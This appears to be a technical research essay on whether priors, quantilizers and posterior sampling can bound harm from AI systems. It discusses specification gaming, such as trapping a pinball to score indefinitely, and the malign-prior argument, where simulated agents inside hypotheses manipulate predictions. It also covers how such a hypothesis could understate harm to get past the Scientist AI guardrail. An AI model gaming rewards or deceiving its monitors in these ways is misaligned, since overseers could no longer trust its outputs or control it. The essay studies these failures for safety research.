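Suppose forgotten timers cause one in five heater failures like the greenhouse owner's. A prior that gives the timer 20% is then more accurate than her own, which gives it 1%. But it is twenty times worse as a base distribution, because the expected cost of a draw is 20 instead of 1. If she gave the timer zero probability, the expected cost would be zero, but if the timer were at fault, she could not discover that however many nights she observed.

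There are two ways to trust a prior. Belief-trust is confidence that its probabilities are reasonable to hold before seeing the data. Cost-trust is confidence that $\sum_h \pi(h)\,c(h)$ is small, so that drawing a hypothesis from the prior and using it would do little harm on average. A quantilizer's guarantee requires cost-trust, but people who choose priors for Bayesian inference usually want belief-trust, and the two conflict in the greenhouse example.

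People usually prefer short theories because they think short theories are more likely to be true. Bengio appeals to Occam's razor when he proposes a length-based prior, and expects the correct theory to have a reasonable length. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues also want the prior to be "epistemically neutral", so that the weight of a hypothesis doesn't depend on whether deploying the resulting system would cause harm. Neutrality stops a designer from steering the system through its prior, but also from giving hypotheses less weight because they are dangerous. A neutral length-based prior therefore has a low expected cost only if the dangerous hypotheses happen to be long.

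A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. If a translator between two programming languages takes 100 bits, a theory's prior probability can differ between them by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. This hardly affects prediction, because the worse language loses at most 100 bits of accuracy in total, however much data there is. But it can greatly affect expected harm, because the harmful theories may be $10^{30}$ times more probable in one language than in the other, and more data won't correct this if those theories fit as well as the true one.

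### Evidence about the base

When the base distribution consists of human actions, experience can justify cost-trust. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the requirement precise by treating an action's performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer has written down, and a hidden reward, which she has not. Human demonstrations are $k$-adequate if their hidden reward averages at least $-k$. The demonstrators' instructions can therefore be incomplete, as long as their behaviour still meets this bound.

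About $3/p$ independent actions without an event are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the event's probability per action is at most $p$. For a probability of at most one in a million, that means about three million uneventful actions. Records of that size exist for some common activities, such as driving.

Nobody has a record like this for a prior over theories, because nobody draws theories at random from a length-based prior and acts on them. An experimenter could start doing so, and the draws would probably be uneventful, since nearly all random programs are useless, but she would need an enormous number of them. Suppose catastrophe is at most $F$ times as likely under the posterior as under the prior, and she wants its chance from one posterior draw to be at most $\delta$. To use this bound, she must show that the chance under the prior is at most $\delta/F$, which takes $3F/\delta$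 uneventful draws. If $F$ is a billion and $\delta$ is one in a thousand, she needs three trillion draws.

Rejection sampling would keep one in $F$ of those draws, which leaves $3/\delta$ draws from the posterior. She would need the same number to test the posterior directly, so testing the prior saves her no draws. The same arithmetic applies to a quantilizer, but a human record already exists, and the same record can be used for any score the designer might later choose.

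A long record can still miss harms that nobody traces back to the action. Taylor worried that ordinary actions may already have a high expected cost for this reason. A trivial action could hasten or prevent a war through a long chain of consequences, and then $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$ is large even though the record shows no harm. The covariance identity makes this less worrying for trivial actions, because there is no obvious reason for the accidental effects of moving a cup to correlate with a high score. There is such a reason for ambitious plans, which score well because they change a lot.

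### Which hidden costs suit a quantilizer

If actions can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, the quantilizer's guarantee weakens or disappears. Carey asks which rule has the best worst-case performance when the designer knows only that the demonstrations are $k$-adequate.

| Hidden harm | Hidden benefit | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | At most $b$ | A quantilizer |
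| At most $b$ | No limit | Always the top-scoring action, or a draw from the base |
| No limit | No limit | A draw from the base |

In the case that favours quantilizers, let $c$ be the net hidden cost, which is negative when an action does hidden good. Since the hidden benefit never exceeds $b$, the quantity $c + b$ is never negative, and the cap on the density ratio applies to it. Subtracting $b$ again gives

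$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c] + \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right) b.$$

In the earlier example, where a faulty score kept the harmful half of the actions, $q = 0.5$ and $b = 100$. The bound is then $0 + 100$, which equals the quantilizer's net cost.

For a posterior, $q^*$ takes the place of $q$. If $1/q^*$ is a billion, a possible hidden benefit of one unit adds almost a billion to the bound. The bound is informative only when hidden benefits are practically zero or the designer counts only harms.

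If harm and benefit are both unbounded, any departure from the base distribution voids the guarantee. An adversary can assign a huge harm to an action that the rule makes more likely than the base does, and a balancing benefit to one that it makes less likely, so that the average under the base distribution stays the same. A Bayesian who updates on any informative data departs from her prior, so she has no guarantee against such harms.

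Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks. In one of them, Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, which he counted as a hidden harm. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human play outperformed agents that maximized the explicit reward. The strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, did much better than plain imitation of the human players at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball and a car-driving task. Only in Video Pinball did the hidden reward have the upper limit that the theorem requires, so the theorem was a poor guide to where quantilization would help. Carey notes that his systems had access only to samples from the base distribution and only approximated a quantilizer.

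### What a hypothesis can cost

A hypothesis has no effect until someone uses it, so $c(h)$ describes a hypothesis together with a use. How well the bound works depends greatly on that use.

Suppose acting on any false theory costs 1 and acting on the truth costs nothing. The expected cost under the prior is $1 - \pi(h^*)$, which is nearly 1 for any prior spread over many theories, so multiplying it by the factor gives a useless bound. But the expected cost of posterior sampling is $1 - P(h^* \mid D)$, which falls towards zero as the data identify the truth. False theories tend to fit worse, so the covariance between cost and fit is negative, which makes the expected cost lower under the posterior than under the prior. Belief-trust is enough in this case, except for false theories that can't be distinguished from the truth using the data.

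A hypothesis can also be a program that someone has to run to get its predictions. If the program contains a capable agent, using its output gives that agent some influence over the user. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar problem. A language model that predicts well may predict the output of other AI systems, possibly without its users realising, and some of those systems may be malign. The proposed remedy is to condition the model carefully so that it predicts humans instead.

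The fixed-truth bound suits this kind of cost quite well, because the cost is fixed in advance: a program contains the agent whatever the data turn out to be. The average probability of drawing an agent-containing program is at most the combined prior of those programs divided by the prior of the truth. The bound is useful only if this ratio is small, and the malign-prior argument is that it isn't.

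The hardest case is a true theory that is dangerous to publish. Suppose a laboratory samples a theory about what makes a virus spread and publishes it. The true theory would help somebody build a worse virus, at a cost of a million, and the false theories do no harm because they don't work. If the true theory is 40 bits long and each bit halves its prior probability, that probability is about one in a trillion, and the expected cost of a draw from the prior is about one millionth. This prior is excellent by the standard of cost-trust. But good data then make the true theory nearly certain, which raises the expected cost of a draw from the posterior to nearly a million.

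The prior was reasonable, the likelihood was correct and the sampler may have been exact. The fixed-truth bound also holds, but it allows an increase of up to a factor of $1/\pi(h^*)$, and the posterior eventually comes close to that limit, so better inference makes the outcome worse.

A quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ would publish the dangerous theory at most about once in a million draws. But it would publish any harmless 40-bit truth just as rarely, which makes it useless for science. A limit on density ratios can't distinguish a useful truth from a dangerous one if both have the same prior and fit the data equally well. That requires assessing the harm directly, for example in a review before publication.

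The Scientist AI design includes a guardrail that does this by withholding answers when it predicts too much harm. This may well be the right response, but it gives up the main attraction of Taylor's constraint, which was that nobody had to know how much harm each action would do. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges that the accompanying safety argument does not cover people who set out to misuse the system.

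### The argument that a universal simplicity prior is malign

The Solomonoff prior, the best-known universal simplicity prior, gives a weight to every program for some fixed general-purpose computer, and each additional bit of length halves that weight. To predict the next bit from a camera, one keeps the programs whose output matches the bits so far and averages their predictions by weight. No computer can do this exactly.

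In the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that much of this prior's weight may belong to programs containing agents who want to manipulate whoever uses the prior. Such a program would predict the camera's output correctly for years, then give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. Until then it fits the data as well as a program that always predicts correctly, so the data don't reduce its odds relative to that program. Critics have disputed most of the argument's premises.

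The argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign begins with the claim that some short programs simulate universes in which agents arise. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. The rules take very few bits to specify and can produce very rich behaviour. The Solomonoff prior ignores how long programs take to run, so the objection that agents might appear only after an astronomical amount of computation is a reason to use a different prior, one that penalises slow programs.

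The argument also depends on some of these agents wanting to influence the prior's users. They could work out that reasoners elsewhere give weight to programs like the one that simulates them, and that those reasoners act on the predictions. Sceptics reply that the agents would gain little, because they would have to simulate many possible universes to find where their influence matters, and would compete with other civilisations for that influence. But most civilisations can decline without weakening the argument much, since the malign programs lose only about three bits of weight if one in ten takes part.

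A program's output comes from some location in its simulated universe, and the agents must also be able to control that location precisely enough to write the right bits there. A comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they might proceed. They choose output locations that they can easily influence, then sample civilisations at random and find the inputs to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff induction. They weight each input by the probability that the civilisation's prior assigns to the agents' universe, and by the value of corrupting the prediction.

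In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objects that the argument requires the agents to understand the prior well enough to control it while lacking the power needed to use it. He doubts that such a gap exists. The agents' own universe is one of the programs in the prior, and it contains their model of the prior, which contains a cruder model of their universe, and so on. One reply in the same discussion is that such gaps are very common, since algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but it does not settle whether the gap exists when the prior contains the agents studying it.

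Which program has the higher prior probability depends on how many bits each one needs. The honest program has to specify our physics and the camera's location within it. A malign program specifies some other physics and an output location, and its weight is multiplied by the fraction of effort the agents there devote to our camera. Suppose, with invented figures, that each set of physical laws takes 400 bits, the camera's location takes 200 and the agents' output location takes 60. If the agents devote a millionth of their effort to our camera, that adds 20 bits. The malign program then needs 480 bits and the honest one 600, so the malign program starts out $2^{120}$ times more probable. But if the camera's location takes only 70 bits, the honest program is about a thousand times more probable.

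Christiano and those who agree with him expect that specifying the camera takes many bits, because it is an arbitrary object in a large universe. The agents can search for whichever sequences matter most to somebody's decisions, and their search adds nothing to the program's length because their intelligence arises inside the simulation. Critics answer that an honest program could use the same shortcut and output "the important sequence that someone is predicting with this prior", though it would have to express that idea in very few bits. Participants on both sides have said that the outcome depends on constants like the number of bits this requires, which no one has calculated.

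Cole Wyeth had a different reason for doubt, which he describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He thought the universal prior represented correct reasoning, so if it assigned a high probability to being in a manipulated simulation, everyone should take that possibility seriously rather than treat it as an attack on the prior. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction has no built-in tendency to expect that an agent or a predictor is computing it. A person who wonders about simulations already knows that she is making decisions, but the prior doesn't include that knowledge.

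Wyeth's original intuition would defend only belief-trust. A sampler that correctly assigns probability to manipulative simulators will still draw the programs they control, and whoever acts on the draw is still harmed. Another suggestion is that a reasoner should behave as if it were outside any simulation. That may be sensible, but it means choosing a prior for cost-trust, because it discards hypotheses that are dangerous to use, however probable they are.

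It is unclear how much this matters for real systems. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that nobody has formalised the supposed counterexample, and that any physical device would use an approximation to which the argument may not apply. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, however, David Matolcsi argues that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the argument and that a more general version works without it. If he is right, replacing the ideal prior with an approximation would not be enough to escape the argument.

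The argument depends on quantities that nobody can estimate to within a hundred bits, so it doesn't establish that any usable prior is malign. But someone who relies on cost-trust has to show that harmful programs have much less prior weight than the truth. Nobody has ruled out the mechanism in the argument, which could give those programs more weight than the truth.

### Sparse dangerous predictors

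The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues, described in the opening section, uses randomly initialized networks in bands of similar training loss as its base distribution instead. It limits the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor to $C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$.

Designers fix a harmful event $H$. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates to calculate how much the release would raise the log-odds of $H$, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its whole deployment behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior $P_n$.

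The full safety case rests on these assumptions:

- The training objective penalises departures from $P_n$ on a fixed dataset, and training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it answers.
- $H$ is hard to bring about by chance, so that causing it takes many coordinated errors or very large ones.
- In every loss band, training multiplies the initial share of dangerous Predictors by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, and it never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at initialization.
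- The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail.

Formally, the theorem needs only the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The proof first bounds the dangerous share of each band by $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ at any point in training. The overall share is a weighted average of the bands' shares, so the same bound applies to it. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants this assumption.

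The argument needs $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be far below $1/R_{\text{shell}}$, which is a much stronger assumption than that it is finite. With finitely many bands, a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ always exists if training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start. Because no share can exceed 1, we can set $C_{\text{bad}}$ to the reciprocal of the smallest positive dangerous share in any band. But then $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous.

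Bengio and colleagues illustrate why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where $H$ is severe harm to 100 users and each case requires 100 wrong safety judgments. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

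An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one, that a Predictor's errors form a vector pointing in a uniformly random direction in $d$-dimensional space. If $m$ of those dimensions bear on the harm, they contain on average a share $m/d$ of the vector's squared length, and a much larger share is extremely unlikely. With a million dimensions and ten thousand harmful ones, the average is 1%, and by the paper's formula the chance of reaching even 2% is below about $10^{-850}$.

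These numbers come from treating errors as unrelated, but a network's errors are often related. A network that has learned one bad rule, such as "slow harm isn't harm", could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one in a thousand Predictors in some band had learned such a rule, and the rule was enough to cause $H$, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues concede that sparsity can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which Predictors vary widely with little increase in loss. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, since neural networks generalise by applying one learned rule to many cases.

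For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the argument is that training receives no signal about the consequences of deployment, so nothing directly makes it concentrate on dangerous Predictors. It could still do so by accident if dangerousness correlated with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether such features predict dangerousness among Predictors with similar loss, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

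Like a quantilizer's guarantee, the argument multiplies a small base mass by a limited amplification, but the limit covers something different and holds for a different reason.

| Guarantee | Base | Limit on amplification | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Trusted distribution over options | $1/q$ for every option | Construction of the rule |
| Posterior sampling | Prior over hypotheses | $1/q^*$ for every hypothesis | Bayes' rule |
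| Predictor theorem | Networks at initialization, within a loss band | $C_{\text{bad}}$ for the dangerous set | Assumption |

Sorting by loss is essential to the theorem. Training makes accurate networks vastly more common than they were at initialization, so no modest cap on that increase could hold for every network. Within a band of similar loss, training has already had its intended effect, and the cap only has to limit accidental concentration on particular networks. But sorting also changes the base distribution from all random networks to those as accurate as the trained one. A random network is very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan, but this is poor evidence that such plans are rare among accurate networks, because a random network is very unlikely to do anything complicated. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that they need the stronger claim about accurate networks.

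None of this establishes cost-trust in the prior over hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues assume that a Predictor that matches $P_n$ perfectly is safe, and say that designers must check or assume this separately for each harmful event and deployment. In an appendix, they consider a posterior that contains models of malicious agents. They argue that if such a model came to dominate, questions about the Predictor's explanations would reveal it. The posterior would also assign a high probability to harms caused by the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

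That is a good reply for hypotheses that describe a malicious agent accurately. But in Christiano's scenario, the agents inside the hypothesis choose its predictions, including the predicted probability of harm, and they would set that probability low when it mattered. The paper's definition of danger relies on the same posterior, so if such a hypothesis dominated, a Predictor that repeated its falsely low probability of harm could be classified as safe.

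## How a misspecified likelihood breaks the guarantee

The $1/q^*$ bound holds even if the likelihood column contains random numbers, so it still holds when the likelihood is wrong. The stronger results, which keep the average cost of a posterior draw at the prior's level or within a factor of $1/\pi(h^*)$ of it, require the data to come from a hypothesis on the list, with the probabilities that hypothesis assigns. A likelihood is misspecified when no hypothesis meets this condition. The stronger results then no longer apply, because there is no $h^*$ to put in the formula.

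The more general factor $K$ is the largest ratio of a data set's real probability to its predicted probability. It still gives a valid bound, but it can grow exponentially with the amount of data. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two hypotheses give heads a chance of 20% or 80%, with equal prior probability. A sequence of $n$ tosses with half heads has a real probability of $0.5^n$ and a predicted probability of $0.4^n$, so $K = 1.25^n$, or about five billion after 100 tosses.

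The factor $1/q^*$ never exceeds 2 in this case, because each hypothesis starts with half the prior. It becomes large only when the best-fitting hypothesis had a low prior probability. Anyone who relies on a prior for safety hopes that it gives harmful hypotheses low probability, but if it does, the factor will be large whenever one of them fits best.

### A harmful hypothesis that gains from a rival's error

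The greenhouse owner now keeps a log of temperatures and considers two theories. Theory A predicts the average temperature correctly but assumes the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, the figure listed on its data sheet. The thermometer is old, and its errors actually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25 degrees. Theory B has the correct standard deviation but predicts temperatures that are 0.16 degrees too high. It also falsely implies that the heater is safe without its cut-out switch, and the log never tests this claim. B is the harmful theory, with a prior probability of one in a million, and A has the rest.

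Neither theory describes the data exactly. The KL divergence from the real distribution $p^*$ to each theory's distribution gives the average log-likelihood that the theory loses per reading:

$$D(p^*\|A) = \tfrac12\left(1.25^2 - 1 - \ln 1.25^2\right) \approx 0.058, \qquad D(p^*\|B) = \frac{0.16^2}{2\times 1.25^2} \approx 0.008.$$

B therefore gains about 0.05 nats on A with each reading, and after $n$ readings its odds against A are typically $10^{-6}\,e^{0.05n}$. The odds are even when $0.05n = \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$, so B overtakes A after about 277 readings. Random variation in the readings can easily move this crossover by a hundred readings or more in either direction. At the typical rate, B's probability is 0.015% after 100 readings, 2% after 200 and 99.8% after 400.

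The factor $1/q^*$ grows at the same exponential rate, from 148 after 100 readings to nearly a million after 400, where it levels off at one over B's prior. If A had been exactly right, the average probability of drawing B would have stayed at or below about one in a million, however many readings were taken. A is right about everything the owner cares about, but its one error, about the thermometer, makes the guarantee inapplicable.

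A length-based prior only postpones this. If B were 100 bits longer than A, it would still catch up after about 1,400 readings.

In this small case the owner could find the mistake herself. After 100 readings, the variance of the errors would typically be about four standard errors above what A predicts. If she then let both theories adjust their noise level to the data, A would gain on B by about 0.008 nats per reading. Correcting the model is the best repair when it is possible, but nobody can inspect the noise assumptions of billions of theories. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

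### Where the posterior ends up

The temperature log follows a general pattern. For independent observations, the law of large numbers makes the average difference in log-likelihood between two hypotheses approach the difference in their KL divergences from the real distribution. The posterior odds are therefore roughly

$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(h' \mid D)} \;\approx\; \frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(h')}\; e^{\,n\left[D(p^*\|h') - D(p^*\|h)\right]}.$$

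The prior ratio between two hypotheses is fixed, while the likelihood ratio changes exponentially with the amount of data. With enough data, the hypothesis on a finite list that is nearest the truth in KL divergence therefore gets nearly all the posterior probability, whatever its prior, as long as that prior isn't zero. If the truth is on the list, it is the nearest hypothesis, at distance zero. For the case where the truth is missing, Berk (1966) proved the classic result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*: under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses nearest the truth in KL divergence, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that posteriors over infinite-dimensional models also concentrate near the KL-minimizing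 points, given conditions on the size of the model and on the prior probability near those points.

Berk also showed that the carrier can contain several hypotheses and that the posterior need not settle on any fixed distribution over them. The fair coin is such a case, because the 20% and 80% hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about a hundred, so the odds are around $4^{100}$ to one in favour of whichever hypothesis chance has favoured.

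If the 80% hypothesis is harmful and has a prior of one in a million, ten more heads than tails makes it more probable than not, since $4^{10}$ is slightly over a million. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a lead at least that large is about 46%. A posterior sampler would then draw the harmful hypothesis nearly half the time, although the real distribution doesn't favour it. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, which rules this out, but that point can still be harmful.

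KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the kind of data the sampler has seen. Harm depends on how somebody uses the hypothesis, often in situations the data don't cover, such as running the heater without its cut-out. A hypothesis with lower KL divergence is therefore not necessarily less harmful.

The logarithm also heavily penalizes a hypothesis for treating a real event as almost impossible. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a log are typing errors, and that a harmless theory gives such entries a probability of $10^{-9}$ while a harmful theory gives them 1%. The first typing error multiplies the harmful theory's odds by ten million, which more than cancels a prior of one in a million. Jewson notes that, for this reason, the KL-nearest parameter can change a lot when somebody removes a single outlier or slightly alters the tails of the model. He adds that more data reduce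 the influence of the prior in ordinary parametric models, but generally don't reduce the effect of misspecification.

### Evidence counted ten times

A likelihood can also misstate how much evidence the data contain. Suppose a harmful hypothesis with a prior of one in a million predicts the results of three coin tosses, while its rival correctly treats them as fair. By luck, all three predictions come true. The data favour the harmful hypothesis by $2^3 = 8$ to 1, so its posterior odds are eight in a million.

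Now suppose the data set contains ten copies of each result, as when ten newspapers reprint one agency report, and the likelihood treats the copies as independent. It multiplies the factor of 8 by itself ten times, and the odds become

$$8^{10} \times 10^{-6} \approx 1{,}074 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the harmful hypothesis.

The lucky match happens one time in eight, and otherwise the tosses refute the hypothesis. With correct counting, the average probability of drawing the hypothesis is one eighth of eight in a million, or one in a million, as the fixed-truth bound requires. Counting each result ten times raises the average to 12.5%. The ratio of the average posterior to the prior therefore rises from 1 to 125,000, although the data contain only three bits of evidence.

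In the temperature log, a modelling error steadily favours the harmful theory, so more data make the outcome worse. Having ten copies of every observation doesn't change which hypothesis is nearest in KL divergence, so new independent data eventually favour a true hypothesis. Before then, a harmful hypothesis can fit the data better by chance, and the mistaken likelihood multiplies its log-likelihood advantage by ten.

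### A harmless nearest hypothesis may not be enough

Making sure that the nearest hypothesis is harmless may not be enough, although Berk's result suggests it is. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case where the posterior stayed away from the nearest hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was also the best one for prediction.

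The experiments used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. One experiment had 50 inputs and another had 100, but only the first four affected the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1. The prior covered models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on. In every model, the noise had the same variance for all data points.

In the control experiments this was true, with a variance of 1/40. In the others, each data point independently had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and its outcome set to exactly zero. Otherwise, it was an ordinary point with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the hypothesis with the four correct weights and a variance of 1/40 was still the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. It also had the lowest squared error of any hypothesis in the model and a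 correct estimate of that error.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well in the control experiments. When half the points were zeros, it favoured models with far too many inputs, and until about 100 observations its squared error was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis. It was also overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered at large sample sizes, but much later with 100 available inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not proof, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs.

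The zeros look like easy data because they lie exactly on the correct regression line. An average over many complicated models can make very precise predictions at zero and vague, inaccurate ones elsewhere. Half the data are at zero, so the average gains more log-likelihood there than it loses on the other points. It therefore scored better overall than the best single hypothesis, even though the hypotheses in it were individually poor.

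A misspecified likelihood is worse for a posterior sampler than for someone who averages predictions over the posterior. When Grünwald and van Ommen scored random draws from the posterior in one run, the draws did terribly until about 100 observations, while the average did excellently. A designer who checks only the averaged predictions would see nothing wrong, but most draws could still be bad hypotheses.

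However, an improbably large lead for the average over a hypothesis drawn from the prior is a warning sign. If the prior and likelihood are right, the probability of a lead of at least $k$ nats is at most $e^{-k}$. At about 90 observations, the lead was so large that its probability under the model was below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points varied slightly around zero. It shows that the posterior can take far longer to approach the nearest hypothesis under a wrong model than under a correct one, so a result about the limit gives little protection to a system with finite data.

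### Learned scores

Some systems have no likelihood to compute, so they use a trained model's score instead. In the Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a learned reward serves as the log-likelihood. Such a score misspecifies the likelihood if it differs from the correct log-likelihood by more than an additive constant.

Write the score as $s(h) = \ln L(h) + e(h)$, where $e(h)$ is its error. Sampling in proportion to $\pi(h)\,e^{s(h)}$ is the same as reweighting the correct posterior by $e^{e(h)}$. The covariance identity, with the correct posterior as the starting distribution, then gives

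$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{score}}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{post}}\!\left(c,\, e^{e}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\!\left[e^{e}\right]}.$$

Even large errors leave the expected cost unchanged if $e^{e}$ is uncorrelated with cost. Errors raise the expected cost if the scorer tends to overrate harmful hypotheses. This could happen if the human raters who supplied the training data couldn't see the harm, or if they preferred persuasive explanations and someone had written the harmful one to persuade. A more extreme case is a hypothesis that contains a capable agent, because the agent might work out what gets a high score.

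The correlation can also arise without any bias towards harm. Suppose the scorer is accurate on ordinary hypotheses but has seen few dangerous ones, so its errors on the dangerous ones are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 nats. Each dangerous hypothesis then has its proper weight multiplied by $e^{e}$, which averages $e^{9/2}$, or about 90. The average is this high because an overestimate of 3 nats multiplies the weight by about 20, while an underestimate of 3 nats removes only about 95% of it.

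If $e(h)$ is always between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the reweighting changes no probability by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ nat for the whole data set, the expected cost is therefore at most 7.4 times that of the correct posterior. But if a scorer adds up scores for a thousand observations and can be wrong by 0.05 nats on each, $\varepsilon$ is 50 and the factor is $e^{100}$. Errors that are negligible when predicting a single observation can thus add up and badly distort the choice of hypothesis.

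The factor of 1 in the well-specified case also depended on the fact that no hypothesis can fit every possible data set well, but a learned scorer can rate the same hypothesis highly on every data set. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats updates that use a likelihood as revisions of belief, and updates that use another measure of fit as a consistent way to choose a randomized decision rule. The formula looks the same in both cases, so it is easy to apply guarantees about beliefs to a distribution that doesn't represent beliefs.

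### Giving the data less weight

A common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call tempering:

$$P_\beta(h) \propto \pi(h)\,L(h)^\beta.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\beta = 0$ it is the prior. Many papers call $\beta$ the learning rate.

If every observation appears ten times, tempering with $\beta = 0.1$ restores the right posterior exactly. But real data sets rarely repeat every observation equally often, and Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

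For the temperature log, tempering only delays the point at which the harmful theory overtakes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the theory gains 0.005 nats per reading instead of 0.05, so it overtakes after about 2,763 readings instead of 277. Any fixed $\beta$ above zero leaves the KL ranking of the hypotheses unchanged. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) similarly finds, in a much more general setting, that the ordinary and tempered posteriors concentrate on the same hypotheses if both are consistent, even under misspecification and whatever the learning rate.

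Tempering helps more when the nearest hypothesis is good and the posterior is slow to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a range of powers. For each one, it goes through the data in order, measuring how well a random draw from the tempered posterior predicts the next observation, and it keeps the power with the lowest total loss. Because it scores draws instead of averaged predictions, it penalizes powers whose posteriors predict well only on average. In their main experiments, SafeBayes far outperformed standard inference when the model was wrong and did only slightly worse when it was right. In a related example with polynomial curves, it chose a power of about 0.4. Choosing the power by the usual Bayesian method, which scores the averaged prediction, did not work.

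SafeBayes is designed to predict well, and other methods for choosing $\beta$ have different goals, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) points out. Jewson's review describes several methods designed to give intervals with the right coverage, but none designed to limit a cost that the designer can't observe. The data may not even reveal which $\beta$ is in use. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) studies one proposed method, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. It proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model, this check can't distinguish between learning rates at all.

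A designer could instead choose $\beta$ to cap the density ratio. Suppose that, for any single observation, the log-likelihoods of two hypotheses never differ by more than $R$. Over $n$ observations, the tempered log-likelihoods then differ by at most $\beta n R$. Every tempered likelihood is at least $e^{-\beta n R}$ times the largest one, and so is their average under the prior. Hence

$$\frac{1}{q^*} \le e^{\beta n R}.$$

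This holds whether or not the model is right, but it requires a finite $R$, which rules out Gaussian errors unless the readings have a limited range. To cap the factor at $F$, the designer can set $\beta = \ln F/(nR)$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With $F = 1{,}000$, $R = 1$ and 10,000 observations, $\beta$ is about 0.0007.

The drawback is that learning practically stops, because all the data together can never shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 1,000. A true theory with a prior of one in a trillion can't rise above one in a billion, even if a million observations support it. A quantilizer with $q = 1/1{,}000$ has the same limitation.

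### Treating the data as approximate

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power that shrinks like $1/n$ by a different argument. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of an ideal data set, which the model describes correctly. The ordinary posterior conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observed data, which is false. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the distance between the two being less than a threshold drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$.

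When the distance is a KL divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The power $\beta$ is nearly 1 for small samples and about $\alpha/n$ for large ones. The $n$ observations count as only $n\beta$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. According to Miller and Dunson, earlier work on tempering kept the power fixed as the data grew.

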